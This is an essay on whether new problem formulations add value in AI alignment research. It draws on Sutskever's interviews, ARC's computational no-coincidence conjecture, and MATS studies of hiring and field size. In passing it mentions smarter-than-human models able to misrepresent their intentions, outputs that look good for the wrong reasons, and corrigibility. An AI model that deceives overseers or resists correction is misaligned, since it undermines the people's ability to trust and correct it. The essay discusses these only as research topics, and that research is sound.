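# Are research ideas cheap in AI alignment? The objection that execution, not problem formulation, is the binding constraint

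## The objection and the decision it bears on

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Much of the field's writing presents problems rather than answers, in the form of lists of open questions, proposals for research programmes, and essays on how a future system could go wrong. People disagree about whether alignment needs more writing of this kind. Some hold that the field already has far more stated problems than people able to work on them, so another adds little. Others reply that good problem statements are rare, or that a precise one attracts researchers who would never otherwise have joined the field.

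The disagreement affects whether a capable researcher should spend a year stating new alignment problems or working on problems that others have already stated. A funder faces the same choice when paying a researcher's salary, and one who prefers proposals on existing directions is in effect siding with the objection. Since the same year can't be spent on both, a new problem statement has to be worth more than a year of work on an old problem to justify the time.

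In many fields, people encounter problems without having to look for them, as doctors do when patients come in. Some alignment problems are like this, since AI systems misbehave in use and somebody has to find out why. But much of the worry concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers can't observe those systems failing, so they first have to describe a failure, argue that it would arise, and find something in present systems on which to study it. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, made a related point to the podcaster Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that alignment is hard to discuss partly because the systems in question don't exist and nobody knows how to build them.

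There is also no agreed criterion for success in alignment. In an earlier interview, in March 2023, Patel asked Sutskever what result should win a billion-dollar alignment prize. Sutskever had been thinking about that question but had no criterion. His best suggestion was to wait some years, perhaps five, and then pay whoever turned out to have produced the main result. He also thought a single mathematical definition of alignment was unlikely, and expected several partial ones covering behaviour in tests, behaviour under adversarial stress, and what goes on inside the network. If he is right, working out what would count as progress is part of the research.

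### The argument

A *formulation* is a statement of a problem, at any level of precision, that shows others what to work on. It can be a single sentence or an unproved conjecture. A *research agenda* is a set of linked problems with an argument for why solving them would help. *Execution* is everything between a stated problem and a checked result, which means proofs, code, experiments, supervision and writing up. The *backlog* is the stated problems that nobody is working on.

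The objection then goes like this:

1. Alignment has more workable problems than people to work on them.
2. When one input is plentiful and another scarce, more of the plentiful one adds little.
3. A new formulation is unlikely to be much better than those in the backlog.
4. A new formulation does not increase the number of people working.

So new formulations add little.

The conclusion is only about the value of one more problem formulation. Someone can accept it fully and still think that the people who first stated the field's problems did its most valuable work, because another formulation can add little when many already exist, however valuable the first ones were.

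Premise 2 relies on the idea of a *binding constraint*, the input whose increase would raise total output most, given how much there is of the others. *Ideas Are Cheap* (Kastelle, 2010) quotes the science fiction writer Charlie Stross, who can come up with half a dozen book-sized ideas in a week of brainstorming but needs six to nine months to write one novel. One such week gives him enough ideas for three to four and a half years of writing. Writing time is his binding constraint, because a seventh idea from a friend would not change the number of novels he finishes, while three free months might.

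The same example shows why the objection needs more than its first two premises. A seventh idea could still matter to Stross if it were much better than the other six, because he would write that book instead. (He admits that some of his ideas are of dubious commercial value, so his backlog is smaller than it looks.) Or the idea could be so good that someone who had never planned to write a novel wrote it, which would increase the total time spent writing. Premise 3 rules out the first possibility and premise 4 the second. Unless both hold, new formulations could be worth a lot despite a long backlog.

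Premise 4 also depends on a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the contribution in question. Patel once asked Sutskever how much later the deep learning revolution would have come if Sutskever, his former adviser Geoffrey Hinton and a few other pioneers had never been born. Sutskever said maybe a year, though he was unsure. He thought graphics processors would have kept improving and large networks would have become easier to train each year, and he could not see how everyone would have missed deep learning. If his estimate is about right, the pioneers' counterfactual contribution was to bring progress forward by a year, which is much less than the whole of what they built.

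Problem statements need the same discount for what would have happened anyway. If someone else would have published a formulation six months later, publishing it now saves only six months. A problem also doesn't get credit for recruiting a researcher who was already going to move into alignment, even if it was the first one she worked on. Execution needs the discount too, but a long backlog of problems helps the objection here, because if nobody is working on a problem, nobody else was about to solve it.

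### Which premise each reply denies

People who reply that good formulations are rare deny premise 3. They can agree that the backlog is long, because they think most of it isn't worth a year of anyone's time.

Rarity alone doesn't support their conclusion, however, because if good formulations are rare, the next one is probably not good either, which is close to what premise 3 already claims. The reply needs a further premise. Perhaps some people can tell a good problem from a bad one before doing the work, so their new formulations are not random draws from the same pool. Or perhaps the rare successes are valuable enough to outweigh all the misses, in which case the expected gain is large even though any new formulation is "unlikely to be much better".

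The other standard reply, that precise problems draw people in, contradicts premise 4 but is compatible with premise 3. A new problem that is no better than fifty old ones could still be the one that a mathematician outside the field finds she can start on. Supporting this reply requires evidence that people came because of the problem and would not have come without it.

Both replies could be right, but they recommend different things. Someone who accepts only the first should look for a better problem than those the field already has, while someone who accepts only the second might do more good by restating an old problem so that outsiders can use it.

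### Where the saying comes from

Much of the objection's appeal comes from a saying much older than alignment, that "ideas are cheap, execution is everything." The best-known similar remark is Thomas Edison's about inspiration and perspiration. O'Toole (2012), in *Quote*, traced the printed versions. In April 1898 the *Ladies' Home Journal* reported Edison as saying that genius was two per cent genius and ninety-eight per cent hard work, and by May 1901 an Idaho newspaper had printed the modern split of one and ninety-nine. Edison was describing where the effort goes, not how much another idea would add, and an input can take one per cent of the hours and still be the one that is missing.

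The language of price has a separate origin. The *Oxford English Dictionary* explains "a dime a dozen" as "so plentiful as to be almost worthless", which combines premises 1 and 2. Zimmer (2019), in *"dime a dozen" (1916)*, found the cartoonist Tad Dorgan using the phrase in the 1910s, mostly about boxers. Popik, in *Million-dollar ideas are a dime a dozen*, found a January 1965 Associated Press report that applied it to ideas for improving Atlantic City.

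Technology investors and founders then adopted this view. The investor Graham, in *Ideas for Startups*, proposed trying to sell a startup idea as a test of its worth. Nobody buys such ideas, so in a narrow sense they are worthless. But a buyer cannot judge an idea without hearing it and has no need to pay once he has heard it, so a price of zero reflects the difficulty of selling ideas as well as their value. The venture capitalist John Doerr said "Ideas are easy. Execution is everything" at a San Francisco conference, as Kerr (2015) reported in *Doerr*. He repeated the line to other investors in *John Doerr NVCA lifetime achievement award acceptance speech* (Doerr, 2019).

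In *Ideas are just a multiplier of execution*, the entrepreneur Sivers went furthest towards turning the saying into an argument. He scores ideas from −1 (awful) to 20 (brilliant), prices execution from $1 (none) to $10 million (brilliant), and multiplies the two. A brilliant idea is then worth $20 with no execution and $20 million with great execution, which he prices at $1 million. He gives no source for the figures and presumably made them up to illustrate the point.

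But his arithmetic, taken seriously, supports the other side. Replacing a so-so idea with a brilliant one gains $15 for someone who does nothing with it, but $15 million for someone whose execution is great. An awful idea with brilliant execution loses $10 million, as one of his readers noticed. If research works anything like this, the choice of problem matters most for the people who are best at execution. Sivers argues that ideas are worthless by themselves, but he gives no argument for premise 3, and his table doesn't include the number of ideas available.

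Less evidence connects the saying with research laboratories. A blogger, stevej (2007), recalls "ideas are cheap" as a mantra at Xerox PARC and Bell Labs, two of the most productive industrial laboratories of the last century, and cites the computer scientist Alan Kay as saying that even good ideas came easily, but it took Bill English and his team to make something of them. Even if this one person's recollection is accurate, both laboratories were full of people hired partly for their ideas, so ideas could well be plentiful there but scarce elsewhere.

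### Sutskever's two positions

Either side could reasonably cite Sutskever's record. He co-authored AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, and has twice discussed with the same interviewer how much ideas matter.

In the March 2023 interview, Patel asked Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, how he divided his time between getting training runs to work and thinking of whole new ideas. Sutskever answered that new ideas were a modest part of the work, important but less so than understanding the results: why a network behaved as it did, what might have gone wrong, and which experiment to run next. He soon added that a lot of time also went into new ideas, and that he didn't much like the framing. His position was milder than the chapter's title, "New ideas are overrated". By a new idea he meant something like "what happens if we try this?",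 and by understanding he meant finding out what is really going on. He called AlexNet "a new understanding of very old things".

That doesn't fit neatly under execution, because working out what an odd result means happens during execution but often produces the next problem to work on. Elsewhere in the same conversation, when asked about AI systems that help with research, he named good ideas and insights as the bottleneck.

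By November 2025 he had left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, and his emphasis had changed. He told Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", that everyone had started doing the same thing, and that the world now had more companies than ideas "by quite a bit". He saw some truth in the Silicon Valley saying that ideas are cheap, but he also agreed with a retort he had seen on Twitter: "If ideas are so cheap, how come no one's having any ideas?"

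He then explained how both could be true. Research has several bottlenecks, including ideas and the computing power and engineering needed to develop them. In the 1990s, on his account, people had pretty good ideas, but their computers were too small to produce convincing results. Now computing power is plentiful enough to test most ideas. AlexNet needed two graphics processors, and no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. So he thinks the binding constraint has moved back to ideas.

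This also makes the two interviews easier to reconcile. He dates an age of research from roughly 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from roughly 2020 to 2025. In March 2023 the leading companies had a recipe that worked, and the obvious next step was to run it with more data and bigger machines. A new idea added little then because the recipe was still producing gains. But his own position had also changed. In 2025 he was running a company with far less money than its rivals, and such a company is easier to justify if ideas are what everyone lacks.

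Patel pressed Sutskever on this point, asking how Safe Superintelligence, if it had fifty ideas, would know which was the next transformer without the computing power of the large laboratories. The transformer, he argued, became the standard design because people confirmed it at larger and larger scales. This is the same objection, that ideas are plentiful but the means to test them are scarce. Sutskever answered that his company had raised $3 billion, that its rivals spend much of their larger budgets on serving customers and building products, and that showing an idea to be right does not take the largest computer in the world. When Patel mentioned public estimates that OpenAI alone spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments, Sutskever replied that this money is spread over many more lines of work.

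When he quoted the saying, Sutskever was talking about companies that build AI, not about alignment research. He came closest to applying it to alignment later in the same conversation, when he said the industry was fixated on self-improving AI because there were "fewer ideas than companies". He offered an alternative, an AI that cares about sentient life, and thought a short list of such ideas would help the companies when the time came. In 2023 he had told Patel that researchers had a pretty good set of ideas for aligning the models of that time, but he warned against underestimating the difficulty of aligning models that are smarter than people and able to misrepresent their intentions. That suggests he sees a shortage of ideas for aligning those smarter models. But these are mostly ideas for solutions, about what to build and how to train it. A field can be short of solutions and still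 have a long backlog of problems, and he didn't estimate how many alignment problems are waiting or how many people could work on them.

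## From a vague worry to a problem someone can work on

Anyone counting the alignment problems that nobody is working on must first decide what counts as a problem. People use "idea" for at least five different things, and the simplest way to tell them apart is by what a newcomer could do with each on the first day.

| Stage | Example | What a newcomer can do on day one | What the next stage costs |
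|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | Nobody may be able to explain why a neural network does what it does | Share it or dispute it | An essay on which part of the worry to study |
| Topic | Arguments about networks that fall short of proof | Start a reading list | Finding a claim that could turn out to be false |
| Question | Does every surprising behaviour of a network have a reason that someone could write down? | Argue for yes or no, and collect examples | Definitions, and finding out which of them fail |
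| Well-posed problem | A conjecture that defines "surprising", "reason" and "write down" | Try to prove it or break it | Choosing a method and a test of success |
| Project | An algorithm that estimates a network's average output, judged by its error in a fixed running time | Start on the first task | The rest is execution |

A problem is well posed when it is precise enough that a competent researcher can start work and tell whether an answer is right. A well-read person can probably turn a worry into a question in days, and the question is hard to get wrong because it commits its author to little. Turning that question into a well-posed problem is harder because any of the definitions can fail, often in a way that nobody notices until someone tries to use the definition.

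The objection's first premise is that alignment has more *workable* problems than people. It is easy to believe that there are more worries than people, but that doesn't support the premise. Published lists often mix problems at different stages. *Computational Complexity Theory*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has 34 numbered subproblems. One is whether there are "good protocols" for training an AI system that has to convince a weaker checker, with "good" left undefined. Another is to prove that the exponential running time of an algorithm in a published proof is unavoidable, as AISI thinks it is, or to find a counterexample. Both add one to the count of 34, although a mathematician could start immediately only on the second.

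### One worry and an old intuition

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on alignment, has taken one idea through all of these stages. It began with the worry in the table. A trained network makes far fewer errors on its training data than a network with random weights, and ARC wants to know what about the trained weights makes the difference. The explanation could be as long as the network itself and just as unreadable to people, provided another algorithm could use it, for instance to estimate how often the network will fail badly.

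Perhaps no such explanation exists. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had an intuition that one must exist, but only some of their colleagues shared it, and such an informal claim was hard to argue about. Partly for that reason, they worked out a formal version in 2023 and published it in February 2025 as *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

The intuition comes from mathematics. In *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?*, Gowers (2023) considered why mathematicians feel confident about things they can't prove. Nobody has proved that all ten digits appear equally often in pi, but mathematicians widely believe it. If 3 turned out to make up 11% of the digits, they would expect there to be a reason, even if it fell short of a proof. Gowers calls this a "no-miracle" principle, meaning that a surprising mathematical statement won't be true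 unless it is true for a reason. He applies it only to sufficiently natural statements and offers criteria for naturalness.

This is still a question in the table's terms. A newcomer could collect striking coincidences and look for reasons behind them. But if she found one with no apparent reason, she couldn't tell whether there was no reason or she hadn't looked hard enough.

### Two versions that failed

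To formalize the principle, ARC needed a setting with many possible coincidences, and definitions of an outrageous coincidence and of a reason. It chose circuits, which are arrangements of simple logic gates that turn one string of zeros and ones into another. It defined a reason as a string of advice about the circuit. An algorithm called a verifier reads the circuit and the advice, then accepts or rejects. Every circuit with the coincidence must have some advice that makes the verifier accept, and almost no random circuit may have such advice.

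ARC's first version used circuits with n input bits and a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. This failed for two reasons. First, random circuits don't behave like random functions. Under some of the most natural ways of generating them, most circuits give the same output on every input, so always outputting 1 isn't surprising. Second, the verifier didn't need any advice, because it could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it saw only 1s. Even with a better way of generating random circuits, the statement would have been true for a reason unrelated to explanations.

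The next version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that the circuit never outputs all zeros. Sampling no longer helps, because even a circuit that behaves randomly has only a 2⁻ⁿ chance of outputting all zeros on each input, so a verifier that tries a modest number of inputs will almost certainly see none. But random circuits of this kind still don't behave like random functions, so ARC dropped this version too.

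Reversible circuits fixed that. Each gate in a reversible circuit gives a different output for every input, so the whole circuit does too and can't collapse into a constant. But this also means that, across all inputs, the circuit produces every possible output exactly once, including all zeros. ARC therefore couldn't reuse the old coincidence and needed one that concerned only part of the string.

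### The statement

The computational no-coincidence conjecture, in its published form, amounts to this:

> Let C: {0,1}³ⁿ → {0,1}³ⁿ be a reversible circuit, and let P(C) be the property that C never turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n zeros. Then there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which reads a circuit C and a string π, such that:
>
> - if P(C) is true, V(C, π) = 1 for some π of length polynomial in the size of C;
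> - for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

Here {0,1}³ⁿ is the set of all strings of 3n zeros and ones, P(C) is the coincidence, V is the verifier, and π is the advice, not the number pi. V(C, π) = 1 means that V accepts. "Polynomial" means that V's running time and π's length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. That rules out checking every input, because the number of inputs grows exponentially. For "random", ARC suggests circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate handles three bits and is chosen at random from the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

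If n = 20, the strings have 60 bits, and 2⁴⁰ inputs, about 1.1 trillion, end in 20 zeros. If C behaves like a random shuffle of all the strings, each of these inputs has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros. We would then expect about a million hits. The chance of no hits is roughly exp(−2ⁿ), which for n = 20 is about 2 to the power −1.5 million. There are at most about 2 to the power 231,000 circuits of the suggested form, so chance alone shouldn't produce even one with the property.

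Some circuits do have the property, though. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns twenty final zeros into twenty ones, and its structure is obvious. The idea behind the conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that accounts for it and that a short string can describe. Unlike Gowers, ARC does not restrict the claim to natural statements, and arbitrary circuits are far from natural. ARC relies instead on the coincidence being too extreme to be luck.

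### What changes at 100 percent

The verifier in the conjecture must accept every circuit with the property, given the right advice, but it is allowed some mistakes and may accept up to 1% of random circuits. ARC has an example in which mistakes look unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible structure. Then only the other 2n bits affect whether an input violates the property. Of the possible settings of those bits, 2ⁿ end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The expected number of such settings is therefore one, and the chance that there are none, so that the property holds, is about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier has no obvious quick way to tell which of these circuits have the property, so it presumably has to accept them all on the basis of the untouched bits.

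Changing 99% to 100% would remove this leeway and, as the Alignment Research Center points out, make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. (The 100% is best read as covering only circuits that lack the property, since the first condition requires V to accept the bit-flipping circuit.) NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a short certificate can prove a "yes", and coNP is the class in which a short certificate can prove a "no". Whether C has the property is a coNP problem, because a single input that breaks the pattern proves that it doesn't. Proving that C has the property seems to require ruling out exponentially many inputs.

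It is also at least as hard as every other problem in coNP. To show this, ARC takes an ordinary circuit and builds a reversible one that leaves the last n bits unchanged if the ordinary circuit outputs 1 and flips them if it outputs 0. The new circuit has the property exactly when the old one never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote reverses this, apparently by mistake.) A verifier that never made mistakes would therefore provide short proofs for every problem in coNP, which most complexity theorists think is impossible. At 99%, the verifier only has to detect that a circuit is non-random in some way that could produce the property, which may be much easier.

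### Has anyone settled it?

Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture, and AISI lists proving it as an open subproblem. But ARC doubts that a proof is possible. It thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

Refuting it would also be very hard. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, a post by glauberdebona on the forum LessWrong, shows that a suitable verifier exists if NP equals coNP. A refutation would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ. This would imply that P and NP differ, settling the most famous open problem in computer science. glauberdebona still leans towards thinking the conjecture is false.

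So the conjecture is less well posed than it looks. Someone can start on it today, but a proof may not exist, and a refutation would be a historic result. A researcher could more realistically hope to find a specific verifier that seems to work and that nobody manages to fool; ARC thinks this is feasible. Or she could find another trick like sampling that makes the conjecture true for an uninteresting reason, which would lead ARC to revise it. Either result would be recognisable progress, though not the proof that AISI lists.

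Other people have proposed changes to the statement. The LessWrong post applies the 99% only to circuits that lack the property. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that this is equivalent to the original as long as the property is vanishingly rare, which he thinks very likely. The post also shows how to push 99% towards 100% with a new verifier that checks a circuit, transforms it into another circuit, and checks that one too. This requires the additional assumption that each extra round removes at least a fixed fraction of the wrong acceptances, and one commenter saw no reason why it should hold. If it does, enough rounds make the error arbitrarily small, although the running time may grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

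*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) moved back towards the original worry by replacing circuits with neural networks. Aaronson is a complexity theorist who has searched for alignment problems that suit his field. He and Dunbar faced the same difficulty as ARC's early versions, that a random network may not behave like a random function. If the neurons use ReLU, a common activation function, the network's outputs for different inputs grow more alike with depth. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that in very wide random networks, with suitable settings, the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition, and so does ReLU shifted down by the right constant.

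Their conjecture concerns random tanh networks with n inputs, each +1 or −1, and n outputs. The coincidence is that no combination of inputs makes every output negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true, but they offer it as the "correct" analogue of ARC's.

As printed, however, the conjecture seems to have a flaw. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making all the outputs negative, so a random network should have about one such input. If the outputs are close to independent, roughly 37% of random networks will have none. A verifier that accepts all of those can't reject 99% of random networks. Requiring only the first half of the outputs to be negative would probably fix this, since the expected number of such inputs would rise to 2^(n/2). The slip is small and both authors know the subject well, but a reader who doesn't try to prove the conjecture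 could easily miss it.

### Where the stages blur

A precise problem can fail to capture the worry that motivated it. Before ARC turned to circuits, it stated a no-coincidence principle for random graphs, in which the coincidence was a huge excess of triangles. By the table's standard this was an excellent problem, since people could start it, finish it and check the answer. The principle was true, and other researchers extended it from triangles to polygons. But it was true for a fairly uninteresting reason, that graphs of this kind don't have room for much structure, and ARC moved on.

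The same could happen to the final conjecture. It would hold if useful advice existed, even if no one could find it. ARC also concedes that a verifier might satisfy the conjecture with advice that doesn't describe a circuit's structure in any natural sense.

A vague question can still guide good work. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its research around a new goal, which it set out in *Competing with sampling*. The obvious way to estimate a network's average output is to run the network on 1/ε² random inputs and take the mean, which gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is that a "mechanistic" method, which works from the network's structure, can be at least as accurate in about the same time.

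ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its rule of thumb is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a rough calculation from a network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic method would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ unless something in the network's structure justified a higher estimate.

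This leaves the central term partly to the judgement of researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), but they have still made progress. ARC reports mechanistic algorithms that compete with sampling on several problems, such as estimating the permanent of a random matrix of +1s and −1s (a relative of the determinant that is much harder to compute). For the average output of wide random networks, it had an experimental demonstration and a proof sketch. The vague term probably did little harm because the rest of the problem was exact, and anyone can measure an algorithm's error and running time. ARC has launched a public contest with the competition site AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms for random networks.

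Vagueness has been a bigger problem in another part of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work. ARC also hopes to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, which it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one of its researchers, says that this hope sounds sensible in English but that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture. ARC has now mostly set this work aside.

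The matching sampling principle also became precise through work on another problem. ARC's researchers had been trying to estimate the probability of very rare outputs. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on that work, they then moved to theory on simpler networks and developed the principle there. The natural first way to state it was flawed, because the mechanistic method receives an explanation of the network, and that explanation could contain the answer. ARC fixed this by giving the network a second input, c, drawn at random. The explanation can't depend on c, and the method has to be accurate on average over all values of c.

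In several cases in this history, people had to look for solutions to discover that they had stated the wrong problem. The verifier that samples solves the first circuit problem as stated, and an explanation that contains the answer solves the first version of the matching sampling principle. Research on AI safety via debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, has followed the same pattern. AISI lists four versions of the method from 2018 to 2025, all inadequate in some respect. The open problem about an exponential-time algorithm comes from a proof about the latest version, so nobody could have stated it before someone found that proof.

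In cases like these, formulation and execution are one activity, which causes trouble for the objection. It treats them as two separate inputs, one plentiful and one scarce. That works for worries and topics, which people can produce without doing any research. But ARC's researchers arrived at their well-posed problems by trying to solve earlier ones, so there was no separate stock of formulating time to cut back. (ARC's work is unusually mathematical. An experimenter may be able to make a question precise more cheaply, by choosing a dataset and something to measure.)

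A defender of the objection could count all of this as execution and conclude that execution was the binding constraint all along, but this makes the conclusion much weaker. "New formulations add little" would then mean only that new worries, topics and loose questions add little, which many people who call formalisation the field's main bottleneck would accept. Counting it this way also changes the choice facing a researcher with a year to spend, because working on an old problem may well give her a better statement of it, and she is less likely to find out which new statements are defective if she only writes them.

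## Whether alignment has more problems than people

ARC's researchers found it hard to separate stating a problem from trying to solve it. But most alignment research is experimental, and a backlog is easier to picture in experimental work, as a list of experiments a team would run with more people. The most direct evidence on premise 1, that workable problems outnumber people, comes from the people who hire researchers.

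MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for a few months, has interviewed employers twice because it needs to know whom they want to hire. Its studies mainly cover technical AI safety, which includes alignment and related work such as testing models for dangerous abilities.

### What employers wanted in 2024

For *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, in anonymous conversations of half an hour to two hours. They sort researchers into three types. *Connectors* originate research agendas, usually from a theoretical picture of the problem. *Iterators* run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next experiment. *Amplifiers* know enough to be useful researchers but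 do their best work managing people and projects.

| Where the work happens | Most wanted | Next | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | A large backlog of experiments and questions |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers | The founder already supplies the ideas |
| Organisations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | The founders can no longer manage everyone |
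| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors | Funders prefer work on existing directions |

Few organisations wanted connectors. Small organisations usually form around one connector's vision, and the founder wants people to pursue that vision rather than another connector. Most would make an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of influential ideas. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of "idea guys" don't have very good ones. Academics valued connectors more than companies or small organisations did.

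Funders of independent researchers gave similar answers. They thought they had plenty of talented applicants, but they wanted more proposals on a few existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas.

In the comments under the study, a co-author reported that many interviewees had said something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors." From this, the co-author made a rough estimate that each of their agendas could absorb more than 100 iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. If so, premise 1 is true by a wide margin.

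### What employers can't see

But employers already have agendas, and this biases their answers. One reader said that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. If thirty organisations each want fifty iterators and no connectors, a survey of them will show no demand for connectors, even if the field would gain a great deal from ten more organisations with new agendas. Someone with a good new agenda often starts an organisation, and a survey of existing employers can't include it. The authors replied that they had deliberately said little about what new organisations need.

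Employers also mostly judge an idea by how much it helps their own work. If a connector states a problem that five other groups take up, the field benefits from the work of all five, but her employer may gain nothing.

The study also has a narrower scope than the objection. It concentrated on research that uses present-day AI methods, because purely theoretical work appeared to offer few openings. Low demand for connectors in that job market is weak evidence about whether mathematicians have enough problems to work on.

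Funders can pay for any agenda they like, so their views should be better evidence than employers' views. But the study's examples of promising existing directions are requests for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large funder that also supported MATS, and the agendas of MATS's own mentors. A funder that has already published a list of the research it wants is in much the same position as an employer. Its preference for existing directions could still be correct, but it isn't independent evidence that new agendas are worth less.

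The backlog is still real, and a team leader who can't get to half of her planned experiments knows that she is short of people. But the backlog's contents matter more for the objection. According to yams and colleagues, the company teams had both experiments they wanted to run and questions "which have not yet been formulated as experiments". For those questions, somebody still has to choose what to measure, on which model, and what result would count as an answer. The authors expected experienced iterators to do this as well as run the experiments.

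So the best evidence for the objection also shows a shortage of problem formulation. These teams had questions but lacked people to make them precise, and they weren't asking for new worries or agendas. This supports the objection when it is applied to another speculative agenda, but counts against it when it is applied to turning a loose question into a well-posed problem.

### Counting problems and people

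Published lists of problems show the same mixture. In 2025 the alignment team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published about sixteen research directions. The team said it would like to see progress on many of them but lacked the capacity to pursue them itself.

The directions vary widely in how developed they are. One is to find out whether a model has "drives, goals, values, or preferences", and Anthropic concedes that questions like this are often vague or ill-defined. Another, on training rewards that contain predictable mistakes, is close to a set of instructions. Such mistakes would arise if human graders kept falling for the same kind of wrong answer. Anthropic suggests starting with a correct reward and adding systematic errors to it. The researcher then makes sure the model understands the errors, perhaps by describing some of them in its prompt, and trains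 it on the faulty reward with whatever remedy she wants to test. She then scores the model with the correct reward. A competent student could start on this immediately and would know at the end whether the remedy had worked.

Anthropic also proposes looking for inputs on which a strong model understands something that a weaker one misses, and knew of no one who had explored this. The proposal does belong in a backlog of research problems, but researchers still need to define "understands something" before they can tell whether a method has found the right inputs.

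Anthropic wrote the list because it often met AI researchers who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks but struggled to identify useful technical work to do now. This is some evidence against premise 1, because these researchers should have had no trouble if workable problems far outnumber people. Perhaps much of the backlog is known only inside teams, in a form that makes sense to people already there.

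Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, has a longer list. According to its *Methodology* page, it covers about 70 agendas and links to about 800 papers and posts, up from about 300 links in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Some of that growth comes from the reviewers looking harder. But people are already working on almost everything on the list, and the reviewers move inactive agendas to a "Graveyard". They also admit that they mostly capture work that is already clear enough to write a paper about. The list therefore measures activity and is unlikely to include problems that nobody has worked on.

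The review can still show where people are scarce. A companion page, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), matches agendas to a list of core problems that the researcher davidad drew up in 2023. The reviewers guess that, if successful, 24 agendas would help with the difficulty of specifying human values and only 6 would help with corrigibility, which means getting a capable system to accept correction or shutdown. This gap exists even though the field has known about both problems for years and neither needed a new formulation to be noticed.

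*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the newest detailed estimate of the field's size, estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work in technical AI safety, at 67 organisations, and another 500 in non-technical work such as policy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The author looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made a self-described intuitive guess.

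Readers thought the guesses were low. The author had estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 technical safety staff, for example, but one commenter believed it had more than 40. Another noticed that the estimates for earlier years had risen between the 2022 and 2025 versions, and calculated that the true number might be 50–100% higher than the present figure, or about 900 to 1,200. The author replied that part of the rise came from using a simpler model, in which every organisation has always had as many staff as it has now.

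The total depends even more on who is counted. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on one group of methods, adjusting a trained model's outputs until it behaves better, which would be most of the 600. The 2026 forum post *PSA* counts only people who work directly on aligning superintelligent systems. It lists ARC, probably a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. A reply put the number doing direct alignment work at a few hundred, because it also counted research on today's models whose lessons may carry over to later ones.

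Dividing 600 people by 70 agendas gives about nine per agenda, but this can't settle premise 1, because an agenda contains many problems and the reviewers could have split the same work into 30 agendas or 300.

If each of the 70 existing agendas could absorb 100 iterators, the figure guessed in the 2024 study, the field would have room for 7,000 people, roughly six to twelve times its present size. AISI has similarly claimed that existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists. The guess of 100 was about agendas at the organisations that MATS interviewed, and some of Arb Research's smaller agendas could surely absorb far fewer. But even at 20 people each, the agendas would have room for 1,400, which is more than the highest estimate of the field's current size. Premise 1 is therefore probably true, at least if "workable" includes problems that people can work on only with a good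 supervisor.

That condition is hard to meet. The same author estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators. At that rate, 7,000 iterators would need 700 to 1,400 managers, about as many people as the whole technical field has now.

### Which part of execution is scarce

Execution needs engineering, supervision, computing power and money. On the latest evidence, supervision is the scarcest of these.

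In the fourth quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders for MATS. He describes his write-up as a synthesis of impressions and "not a quantitative study". He found that many talented junior researchers were entering the field but that organisations couldn't absorb them. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people before the quality of the work falls, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who need almost no supervision and can set their own research agendas. This makes it harder for juniors to get the experience they need to become supervisors.

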